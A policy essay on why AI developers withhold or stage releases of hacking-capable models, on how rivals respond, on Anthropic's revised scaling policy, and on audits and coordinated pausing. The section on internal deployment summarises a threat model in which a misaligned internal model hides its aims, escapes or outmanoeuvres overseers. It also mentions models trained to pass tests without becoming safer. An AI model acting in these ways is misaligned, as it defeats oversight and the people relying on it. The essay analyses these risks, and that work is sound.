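Landolt and colleagues found that giving a better model to both sides at once hardly helped the defender, but giving it to the defender first did. With two flaws to repair, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. With one flaw, the best head start was about 12 weeks.

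The public waited 63 days for Fable 5, much less than 168. But Fable 5 did not answer requests for hacking help, so unless attackers had found equally good tools elsewhere, the defenders' head start continued after the launch and passed 168 days on 22 September. The stated purpose therefore fits Anthropic's long restriction on hacking functions quite well, but it doesn't explain why people had to wait nine weeks for help with ordinary writing and programming. Anthropic may have needed that time to build classifiers that could separate hacking requests from ordinary ones, or it may not have had enough chips.

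These figures are too uncertain to serve as a deadline. The researchers could not measure the losses from delay, so they chose a value that made a head start of intermediate length best. Higher losses would make the best head start shorter. They considered at most three flaws at a time, while Anthropic claimed to have found thousands. They also left out rival developers, who could end the head start by releasing a similar model. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* adds that attackers who expect repairs will hurry, so extra spending on defence can cost more than the harm it prevents.

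By assumption, the developer in the model also cares about the defender. A developer that cared only about the cost of delay would release at once. A cautious developer would therefore be expected to delay for the right length of time, but a company that wanted to look cautious could calculate the same delay and copy it.

### The objection from internal deployment

A developer that withholds a model but keeps using it internally still gets the research advantage. If the model makes research 20 per cent faster, the developer does 10.8 weeks of work in nine weeks and gains 1.8 weeks on a rival without such a model. A company determined to beat its rivals might think that worth some lost sales.

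*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post written about four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, argues that such delays may even make the world more dangerous. Companies use their internal models to build the next ones. If an internal model has harmful aims, or secretly serves a few people, it can pass this on to a more powerful successor. Testing that successor just before public release may come too late, because it may already be able to escape, hide its aims or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it.

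The post also argues that the public and most officials can't prepare for abilities they have never seen, and that a large gap between internal and public models concentrates power in a few companies. Its author tentatively recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use, and thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The case for delay is also good, and the author accepts part of it. Holding back the first models that could help people cause a catastrophe probably reduces misuse in the short term. A public release also lets competitors copy the model or use it in their own research, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing. A company that learns to delay its products may later be more ready to restrict its own use of its models.

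For hacking, a short delay seems well worthwhile, because flaws repaired in that time stay repaired whatever companies release afterwards. The author replies that giving a model to a few partners misses most of the benefits of public release. That is true of public understanding, but much less true of repairs to widely used software, because a fairly small number of organisations maintain it. The argument against delay is stronger for models that can do most AI research themselves, because the main danger from those models begins inside the company.

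Whether internal use of a withheld model undermines the developer's stated reason for withholding it depends on the danger. If Anthropic feared that criminals would use Mythos Preview, it could consistently let its own staff use it. A developer that fears a race defeats part of its purpose if it uses the model to build a stronger one, but not if it uses the model for safety research, as Anthropic said it did with Claude in 2022. If a model ignores its instructions, the developer's own systems are also at risk, so a cautious company would limit internal use. OpenAI did this with some of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, but it is unclear how far it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra after cancelling the launch.

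### The tests applied to four cases

The favourable answers in this table do not carry equal weight.

| Test | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude (2022) | Mythos Preview (2026) | GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer announce the delay at the time? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the model ready? | Yes | Unknown | Yes, but without safeguards | No, it had faults |
| Could the developer afford to serve it? | Not relevant | Unknown | Probably to some customers | Probably |
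| Did partners pay for access? | Unknown | No partners known | Mostly with free credits | No partners known |
| Did the delay outlast a rival's launch? | Yes, by about two months | Yes, by 3.5 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did release follow a safety condition or new hardware? | Neither | Neither; it followed ChatGPT | New safeguards | Never released |
| Did outsiders confirm the danger? | In part | No | Yes | Unknown |
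| Did the disclosure embarrass the developer? | Not by itself | No | No | Yes |
| Did the developer limit its own use? | Unknown | No | Only briefly | Unknown |

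## Do rival developers respond to a held-back release?

If Brundage is right that companies cut corners because they expect others to, a believable act of restraint by one developer should lead others to show more restraint. Two episodes provide a partial test of this. Several developers limited their own releases after OpenAI staged GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restricted models that were good at hacking.

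### What would count as a response

A rival could match the restraint, speed up to overtake the developer, publicly dismiss the danger (as Altman did when he accused Anthropic of marketing through fear), or carry on as before. Outsiders can see a restricted launch or a public statement, but they can't watch the training runs in which a company speeds up, so rivals may look more restrained than they are.

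Even a rival that also holds back its model may not believe the warning. Restricted access may suit its business, for instance if it wants to sell a security product to vetted customers. It may also fear blame, because once one developer has restricted a dangerous model, a competitor that sells a similar one to everybody will look reckless after the first serious attack. In the earlier game, this precedent raises *h*, the commercial damage that any developer avoids by waiting, so a follower's restraint is weaker evidence of caution than the first developer's.

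Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival believes the warning. Suppose also that the rival would match the restraint 90 per cent of the time if it believed the warning and 60 per cent of the time if it did not. If the rival does match it, the observer should raise that estimate only to 39 per cent.

### Who copied the GPT-2 release

In August 2019, six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI said that two other teams had explicitly adopted a staged approach similar to its own. That May, Hugging Face, then a developer of language-processing software, had published a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 and decided not to release the large version of the model. The same month, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, kept its larger versions private and studied how to detect the text they generated.

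AI21 Labs, a start-up, followed in August. It published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. AI21 based this explanation on what other developers had published rather than on tests of its own model, so the explanation is at least as consistent with wanting to stay within the accepted limit as with fearing misuse. The Grover team's work on detection is better evidence that the team took the danger seriously.

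OpenAI's example therefore probably affected what others published, but it had no visible effect on what they built. By August, at least five groups had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Nobody had publicly released a copy of the full model until the Brown students published theirs.

OpenAI also found it hard to discuss restraint privately with other developers, because the conversations involved proprietary systems and it often wasn't clear whom to approach. A public example avoids both problems, though it doesn't show whether other developers have agreed to follow it.

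### Restricted hacking models in 2026

By the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all limited who could use their models for hacking.

| Date (2026) | Developer | What it restricted | Who got it first | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Riskier security work with GPT-5.3-Codex | Verified users and invited teams | The same model with safeguards |
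| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Older models |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders | GPT-5.4 with safeguards |
| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5 with safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Existing partners | Fable 5 |
| 21 July | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
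| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Members of its Fairwind Program | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions | A small group of testers | Astra without them, within days |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders | Older models, until 13 October |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had already announced identity checks for risky security work two months before Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI said it wanted defenders to get its most capable tools first, because many developers would soon offer models with hacking skills, some with public weights.

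People read OpenAI's April launch as a reply to Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called it in effect a direct response to Project Glasswing. Willison's *14th April 2026* (2026) described GPT-5.4-Cyber as apparently OpenAI's answer to Mythos, though he admitted missing OpenAI's February programme. OpenAI had been using the method since February, although it may well have timed the April announcement to compete with Anthropic.

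#### How alike were the restrictions?

OpenAI used identity checks to give more people access to its cyber tools, while Anthropic limited access to a few dozen organisations it had chosen. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) drew this contrast. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) sets out OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its programme, although GPT-5.4-Cyber went to a smaller group first. OpenAI did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also said its existing safeguards were good enough for a broad release of its current models, and probably of more powerful future ones.

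OpenAI also gave up much less than Anthropic did in April. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. For example, GPT-5.5-Cyber would try an attack on a live test server, which GPT-5.5 refused to do even for verified defenders. Everyone could already buy GPT-5.5, so OpenAI lost few sales by restricting the more permissive version.

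Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That it did so after OpenAI doesn't show that it copied OpenAI, since any company that wants to sell a strong general model without helping criminals will probably arrive at something like this.

Google's reason for restricting Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber closely resembled Anthropic's. Quartz (2026) quoted two Google security leaders who said that the technology had good and bad uses and that frontline defenders should get a head start. But Quartz cited CNBC's view that the release helped Google catch up with Anthropic, an early leader in using AI to defend software. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reports that Google was already using the model on its own code, including Chrome and Android, and had not said how it would choose outside users. Google then limited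 the next version to a programme for governments and critical infrastructure, according to Enterprise DNA's *Google gates its new cybersecurity model behind a gov/critical-infrastructure access program*.

Argon is the closest match to Mythos Preview, because Google held back its new general model as well as a security version. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model on 30 September as suited to coding, office work and cyber defence. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that a select group of defenders would get it first. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google said releasing such a model safely required "a phased approach" and testers' feedback would help it strengthen the safeguards.

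Kavukcuoglu announced on 13 October that everyone could use Argon, ending a 13-day restriction. The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5, but Google may have given up more by delaying Argon than 13 days suggests, because models now go out of date quickly. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) reports that Google removed Argon from its Gemini app on 18 November, 49 days after announcing the model, so the restriction covered about a quarter of that time.

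#### What the order of events can show

The dates rule out the idea that Anthropic invented restricted access for hacking and the others then adopted it. They can't show why each company acted, because all three were also responding to the same events.

The US government was one influence the developers shared. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were both working with government agencies to decide who would get access. According to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Google announced Argon's restriction a day after its chief executive signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House, and the company was giving the government early access to the model. Google also had the July break-in at Hugging Face as a warning. It could have restricted Argon for any of these reasons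 even without Mythos Preview.

The models' similar abilities may be enough to explain the developers' similar release decisions. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.4 High for hacking under its own rules, so it could judge the danger without relying on Anthropic. Emails or launch plans showing that OpenAI or Google changed course after 7 April would be much better evidence of influence than the dates are.

OpenAI made the clearest public objection to Anthropic's approach. It objected to limiting access to a small, hand-picked group, but it still checked users itself. In an action plan that spring, OpenAI argued that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay concentrated, which supports giving it to many defenders quickly. A developer that publishes its weights rejects restricted access in practice. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* mentions a letter led by Nvidia that defended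 open weights in the name of open science, though a signatory could still want to restrict an unusually dangerous model.

### Why a sincere warning can look like a trick

A company that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to warn of danger even if there is none. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, examines how this incentive affects genuine warnings. It assumes two competing laboratories, each with a private system that gives early evidence of danger. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

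The paper finds a *hysteresis trap*, where hysteresis means that behaviour depends on past events as well as present conditions. Laboratories demand too much evidence before they act because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together.

An example with numbers that are not from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a laboratory loses 20 by running a safety project, which prevents a disaster that would lose it 100. If its rival races ahead without a project, the laboratory falls behind and loses another 40. Assume that getting ahead of the rival brings no gain. If the rival is also running a project, the laboratory should run one when the chance of disaster is above 20 per cent. If the rival is racing, that threshold rises to 60 per cent.

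When the chance of disaster is between 20 and 60 per cent, both laboratories may race or both may run projects, depending on where they started. If both are racing and new evidence raises the chance from 10 to 50 per cent, neither will stop alone. If both were already running projects, they would continue them on the same evidence.

The paper's other result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in the evidence it shares with a rival by selecting that evidence to make a warning sound more severe. The rival can't easily tell whether the laboratory did so out of honest alarm or to slow the rival down.

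To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that real danger exists 10 per cent of the time and that a laboratory always warns its rival when it does. If it also warns half the time when there is no danger, a warning means that danger is only 18 per cent likely:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.18

If the rival needs at least a one-third chance that the warning is true before it will pay for a safety project, it will ignore the warning, even when it is true. If the laboratory gave false warnings only a tenth of the time, that chance would be 53 per cent and the rival would act.

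The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. If the rival in the example could detect and discard four in five false warnings, a warning that passed its checks would again mean a 53 per cent chance of danger, even though the laboratory still exaggerated half the time. It also offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI scheming.

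This conclusion helps explain why restricting access to models' hacking capabilities spread so easily among the leading developers, which by 2026 could all test their own models for the same skills. But a rival that can nearly confirm a warning on its own also needs it least. A developer far behind the leaders would learn the most from the warning but has more reason to suspect a trick.

### How restraint advertises a lead

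When a developer announces that it is withholding a dangerous model, rivals learn that it has one. They also learn that the capability is achievable, which Howard considered the most important part of the GPT-2 announcement. When Google announced Argon, for example, it claimed that the model had found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier leading models had missed.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Competitors could conclude that OpenAI was further along than even Astra, which it had only just released, suggested.

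A rival that learns it is behind may cut corners even if a withheld release convinces it that the other developer is being careful. In the earlier example from Askell and her co-authors' formula, a company earned 4 if both it and its rival took care, and it chose to take care if it thought the rival more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose the company now learns that it is behind, so that mutual care is worth only 3.5 to it. It then takes care only if it thinks the rival more than 67 per cent likely to do so, and a withheld release that raised its estimate to 80 per cent would still persuade it. If mutual care is worth only 3, the company cuts corners even if it is certain that the rival will take care.

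*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to this worry. Participants in a race chose between safe and unsafe development under three maximum levels of private risk. The experiment was designed to separate the effects of that risk, participants' attitudes to risk and their position in the race, and falling behind drove unsafe choices. The effect may be weaker in the industry, because laboratories have lawyers, customers and safety staff, which the participants did not.

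Other work suggests that revealing a lead is sometimes harmless or even helpful. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, compares races in which each competitor's capabilities are unknown to everyone, known only to that competitor, or public. A race is more decisive in their model when a small lead in performance has more effect on who wins. If luck matters a great deal, nobody gains enough from cutting corners to justify the risk of an accident, and the race is safe whatever competitors know. In somewhat more decisive races, private knowledge is the most dangerous, partly because a company may wrongly believe that it is behind. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

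A withheld release doesn't quite match their public case, since the developer reveals only its own capability and chooses which results to show. Still, their result implies that an announcement does most harm when rivals think a small lead will decide everything. Some officials talk about the contest with China this way. Axios quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters".

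*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that even a limited disaster would not slow a race between developers, because the loser expects to get almost nothing. A competitor that believes it is ahead may even speed up. The disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for damage. If a disaster would not slow the race, an announcement that one company has held back a model seems even less likely to do so.

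In another model, which Clark (2026) summarised in *Import AI 468*, the outcome depends on how much firms trust each other. With very low trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, rational firms rarely race forever. But if firms can quickly see whether a rival has stopped, each may wait for the other to stop first, because it loses little by waiting for confirmation. At moderate trust, somewhat better transparency can therefore prevent an early stop, although very fast detection makes stopping possible again.

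Rivals can see at once whether a model is on sale, but not whether its developer has stopped training the next one. They may therefore match a restricted release but keep racing in training. Developers did much the same in 2019, when they kept their largest models private while continuing to build them.

A developer can keep its lead secret by withholding a model without announcing it, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022, although the rumour about ChatGPT's timing shows how a leak might reveal that lead. As long as the model stays secret, withholding it gives rivals no reason to hurry or to take more care.

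## What would make a held-back release more credible?

A developer can make its restraint easier to check by publishing its conditions for withholding a model, and for releasing it later, before it knows how the model will perform. OpenAI did not do this for GPT-2.

### Conditions published in advance

Anthropic was the first company to publish a full policy of this kind, and 11 others later adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs, and listed the safeguards required at each level. If its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The company called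 this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

Anthropic also explained how it would know when to pause. It would test a model every three months, and each time its effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to give warning with a sixfold margin before the capabilities it was worried about. A model would reach the third level if, for example, it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic would release such a model only if experts attacking its safeguards failed to get help that made a catastrophe significantly easier.

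The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Such a reserve is close to what Quek calls a reducible cost, because money set aside for a pause can't be spent on chips, and the company gets the full benefit only if it pauses. But outsiders couldn't see whether the reserve existed.

The policy's weakness was that Anthropic could change it. The board could approve a revision after consulting the trust that appoints some of its directors. The 2023 version also allowed for a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, but under it other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The second version, in October 2024, weakened this rule so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic's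 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

#### What changed in February 2026

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. It separated the safeguards it would adopt whatever its rivals did from those it recommended to the whole industry but would not commit to alone. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

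Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will wait until it can match them.

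The first promise applies when a company has a clear lead and is therefore unlikely to lose its market to a rival by waiting, and it lapses when that loss becomes more likely. That makes the delay easier for a company indifferent to safety to copy. But a leader's delay also prevents the most harm, because nobody else is about to release a similar model. Neither promise covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged to fall short of "highly capable". Williams and Freund also note that the new policy no longer mentions hacking, the danger that led Anthropic to restrict that model.

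Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also done less than it hoped, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It argued that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Futurism reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

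Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that companies can't predict well enough which promises will improve safety. Anthropic might have had to stop development for years to meet the old policy's highest security standards. He also thinks that if one company slowed down alone while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, it would probably look like crying wolf.

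Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with admitting the change before it had to break its word, but says it must still lose trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had earlier rebuked a critic for saying that the conditions for a pause were unclear. Karnofsky answers that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

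Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking its promise. This seems fair, because a company that can break promises without penalty whenever it has a good argument will look for such arguments. Williams and Freund prefer, on balance, the honest revision to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, but they count the loss of a possible signal against it. They argue that a real pause would have shown convincingly that the company took the risks seriously, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk and then justifying a release would not have the same effect.

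#### What a revisable promise can signal

A promise restrains a developer only as much as the smallest penalty for getting out of it. In the earlier example, a penalty of 150 stopped an indifferent company from breaking its promise for a gain of 100. The same penalty won't stop a company that can rewrite the promise first and lose only 40 from criticism.

Observers can still learn about a developer's caution from a promise it is free to revise, when keeping that promise comes to require a large sacrifice. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer is cautious, and that 80 per cent of cautious developers would keep such a promise, compared with 20 per cent of indifferent ones. Their estimate should rise to 63 per cent if the developer keeps the promise, and fall to about 10 per cent if the developer weakens it.

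These figures change if, as Karnofsky argues, lone pauses often do no good, because many cautious developers will then abandon them too. If only 40 per cent of cautious developers would keep the promise, weakening it lowers the estimate only to 24 per cent, and keeping it raises the estimate only to 46 per cent. Anyone who excuses Anthropic's revision on these grounds should therefore expect to learn less from promises of this kind.

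A notice period would discourage developers from weakening their policies. Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July 2026. It currently undertakes to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it could in principle weaken a rule on the day of a launch. Suppose that any weakening took effect only after 60 days, and that each day of delay reduced the developer's payoff by 1. A developer that changed its mind once its model was ready would lose 60, which is more than the 50 that an indifferent developer would at most give up to be thought cautious in the earlier game without publicity. It could give notice before the model was ready, but observers would then know that it meant to leave itself a way out.

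Notice periods don't help if the developer avoids finding the danger. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A developer could reduce this problem by also committing to what it will do when tests are inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic cautiously turned on its third-level safeguards without proof that its model needed them.

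### Checks by outsiders

A developer that designs and grades its own tests can meet almost any condition it sets. Outside evaluators could check whether the model was dangerous, whether it was ready to sell, and why the company held it back.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra show that outsiders can check whether a model is dangerous. To check whether a model is ready for release, they need to know which version they are testing. A company could give them a rough version to make a delay look necessary, or one without safeguards to make the model look frightening. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, note that the version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined differed from the one OpenAI deployed. They suggest comparing two versions' answers to a secret set of questions, or having the company that supplies the computing power confirm a digital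 fingerprint of the weights. But developers keep updating their models, so evaluators would have to repeat these checks.

The reason for a delay is the hardest part to verify, because it depends on what managers were thinking. Company records help, but managers who expect an audit can write them with the audit in mind. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to accept embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Evaluators inside a company could observe managers' debates before a decision and see whether they raised safety before or after the chip shortage. Managers might still discuss their real reasons where evaluators aren't present.

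The value of embedded evaluators depends on what they may see and publish. Anthropic's existing rules for outside reviews of its risk reports require a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They may publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct, but not confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. An evaluator under the same terms could confirm that a model was dangerous but might be unable to say that it was too expensive to serve, as sceptics suspected of Mythos Preview.

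Brundage suggests getting round this with a neutral auditor, who can confirm that a claim is true without publishing the evidence. For a withheld release, the claim might be that the developer could have served a thousand paying businesses on the day it announced the delay. Brundage also proposes rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, modelled on those the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud. An engineer who knew that a "safety delay" was a failed product launch would then have a reason to come forward. Rewards can also tempt people to leak secrets or invent misconduct, so someone would have to screen the reports in confidence.

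### What the delay cost

An evaluator may confirm that a company delayed a model for safety without knowing how much the company gave up. Estimates of the cost of the Mythos delay vary widely, mainly because Anthropic has not published the figures that would narrow them. Four kinds of information would help.

| Information | What it would help observers judge | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
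| Serving capacity | Whether the company had chips for more customers | It could count chips that other products needed |
| Orders it turned away | How many sales it lost | Customers could place orders that committed them to nothing |
| Its own use of the model | What it gained by keeping the model to itself | Hours of use are a poor guide to value |
| Payments from partners | How much revenue it kept | List prices could hide free credits |

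Observers need four figures to judge what a company gives up by delaying a release, because any one alone can exaggerate the sacrifice. Suppose a company turns away orders worth $300 million. It uses the same chips to sell $200 million of access to an older model, earns $20 million from selected partners, and gains $30 million from having the new model to itself. The delay then costs it $50 million, a sixth of the value of the rejected orders.

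Some sensible preparations for a pause also make it a weaker signal of caution. Alaga and Schuett cite advice that developers should plan other work for chips that a pause would leave idle, and should avoid promising release dates. A company that follows this advice can stop more easily when it finds a danger. But it also loses less by stopping, and outsiders have no promised date to measure the delay against.

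Companies have good reasons to keep these figures private. A competitor that knew a company's serving capacity could better judge how many customers it could win before the company expanded. A full account of how researchers use an unreleased model would reveal their plans and might help thieves decide what to steal. Anthropic has promised that its risk reports will cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than its public ones, which would disclose some of this information. But these reports are about danger, so they may not show how much the company gained by using the model.

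An auditor could publish the cost of a delay as a range, or publish the exact figure a year later. By then the figure would not help rivals respond to the delay, but it could still affect the company's reputation and so influence its next decision. If auditors can check the cost, a company that gave up a great deal has reason to let them report it, so a refusal suggests that the cost was small. This inference is weaker for a company with secrets to protect, since it might refuse even after an expensive delay.

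### A rule for everyone

Published costs can make a sacrifice more convincing, but the developer that makes it may still lose customers to a less careful rival. Alaga and Schuett propose *coordinated pausing*, under which one model's failure in a safety test stops similar work at every participating company. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
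2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers are told of the failure and stop the same work on similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with help from auditors.
5. Developers resume only after reaching a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that stopped them.

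The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, agreements with a common auditor, or law. Alaga and Schuett find the common auditor particularly promising in the near term, but think the law should eventually require developers to test their models and pause if they fail. Under a contract, a company can pay the penalty and carry on, so they suggest tying penalties to revenue to make that too expensive.

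The proposal depends heavily on what counts as a similar model, which it doesn't define. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had failed a shared test, an auditor might have stopped OpenAI's launch too, or might have decided that the weaker GPT-5.4-Cyber was different enough to go ahead.

Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to protect its position, and if there were several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might do the same to catch up. Open testing methods and protection for whistleblowers would make such abuse riskier for companies. But developers who know the tests too well can train models to pass without making the models safer, so auditors would have to keep some questions secret.

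#### The competition-law problem

Competition law exists partly to stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back products. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts may not accept public safety as a defence if they find that an agreement harms competition.

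Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to reduce the antitrust risk, though they say they are not competition lawyers. Each developer could make its own commitment without consulting the others. A shared auditor could pass on news of a failed test, so that competitors don't exchange plans or commercially sensitive information. They also say participants should not fix prices or output, or retaliate against companies that refuse to join. Lawmakers could also grant an exemption, as they have for matters of public importance in other industries.

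These precautions reduce the scheme's legal risk but may make it less reliable, because developers who can't discuss their plans have to guess whether the others will pause. A law requiring developers to pause would address both problems, but it would take time to enact, and companies may lobby to weaken it.

#### What a rule conceals

A binding rule can protect the public better than voluntary restraint while making it harder for observers to tell which companies are cautious. In the earlier game, a delay costs 100 and brings no publicity. If 300 of 1,000 developers are cautious and there is no rule, those 300 withhold their models and the other 700 release theirs, so everyone can see who the cautious ones are. If the law imposes a fine of 200 for releasing, all 1,000 wait, and an observer who calls any one of them cautious has only a 30 per cent chance of being right.

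This loss may hardly matter to rivals. They wanted to know whether a competitor was cautious mainly to predict whether it would take care, and they can predict that directly from an enforced rule. Such a rule can work even when companies don't trust each other. In one version of Askell and her co-authors' example, a company always gains 1 more by cutting corners than by taking care, whatever it believes about its rival. With a fine of 2 for cutting corners, it always does better by taking care.

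Regulators still have reason to care about a company's character, because no rule covers every danger and an indifferent company will do only what the rules require. They can learn more about its character from what it does beyond those requirements. A company might report a failed test that nobody else would have found, or support a stricter law that would hurt it more than its rivals. If the law requires a three-month delay and a company waits five months, only the last two are evidence of its caution, and observers should judge them by how much the company lost by waiting the extra time.
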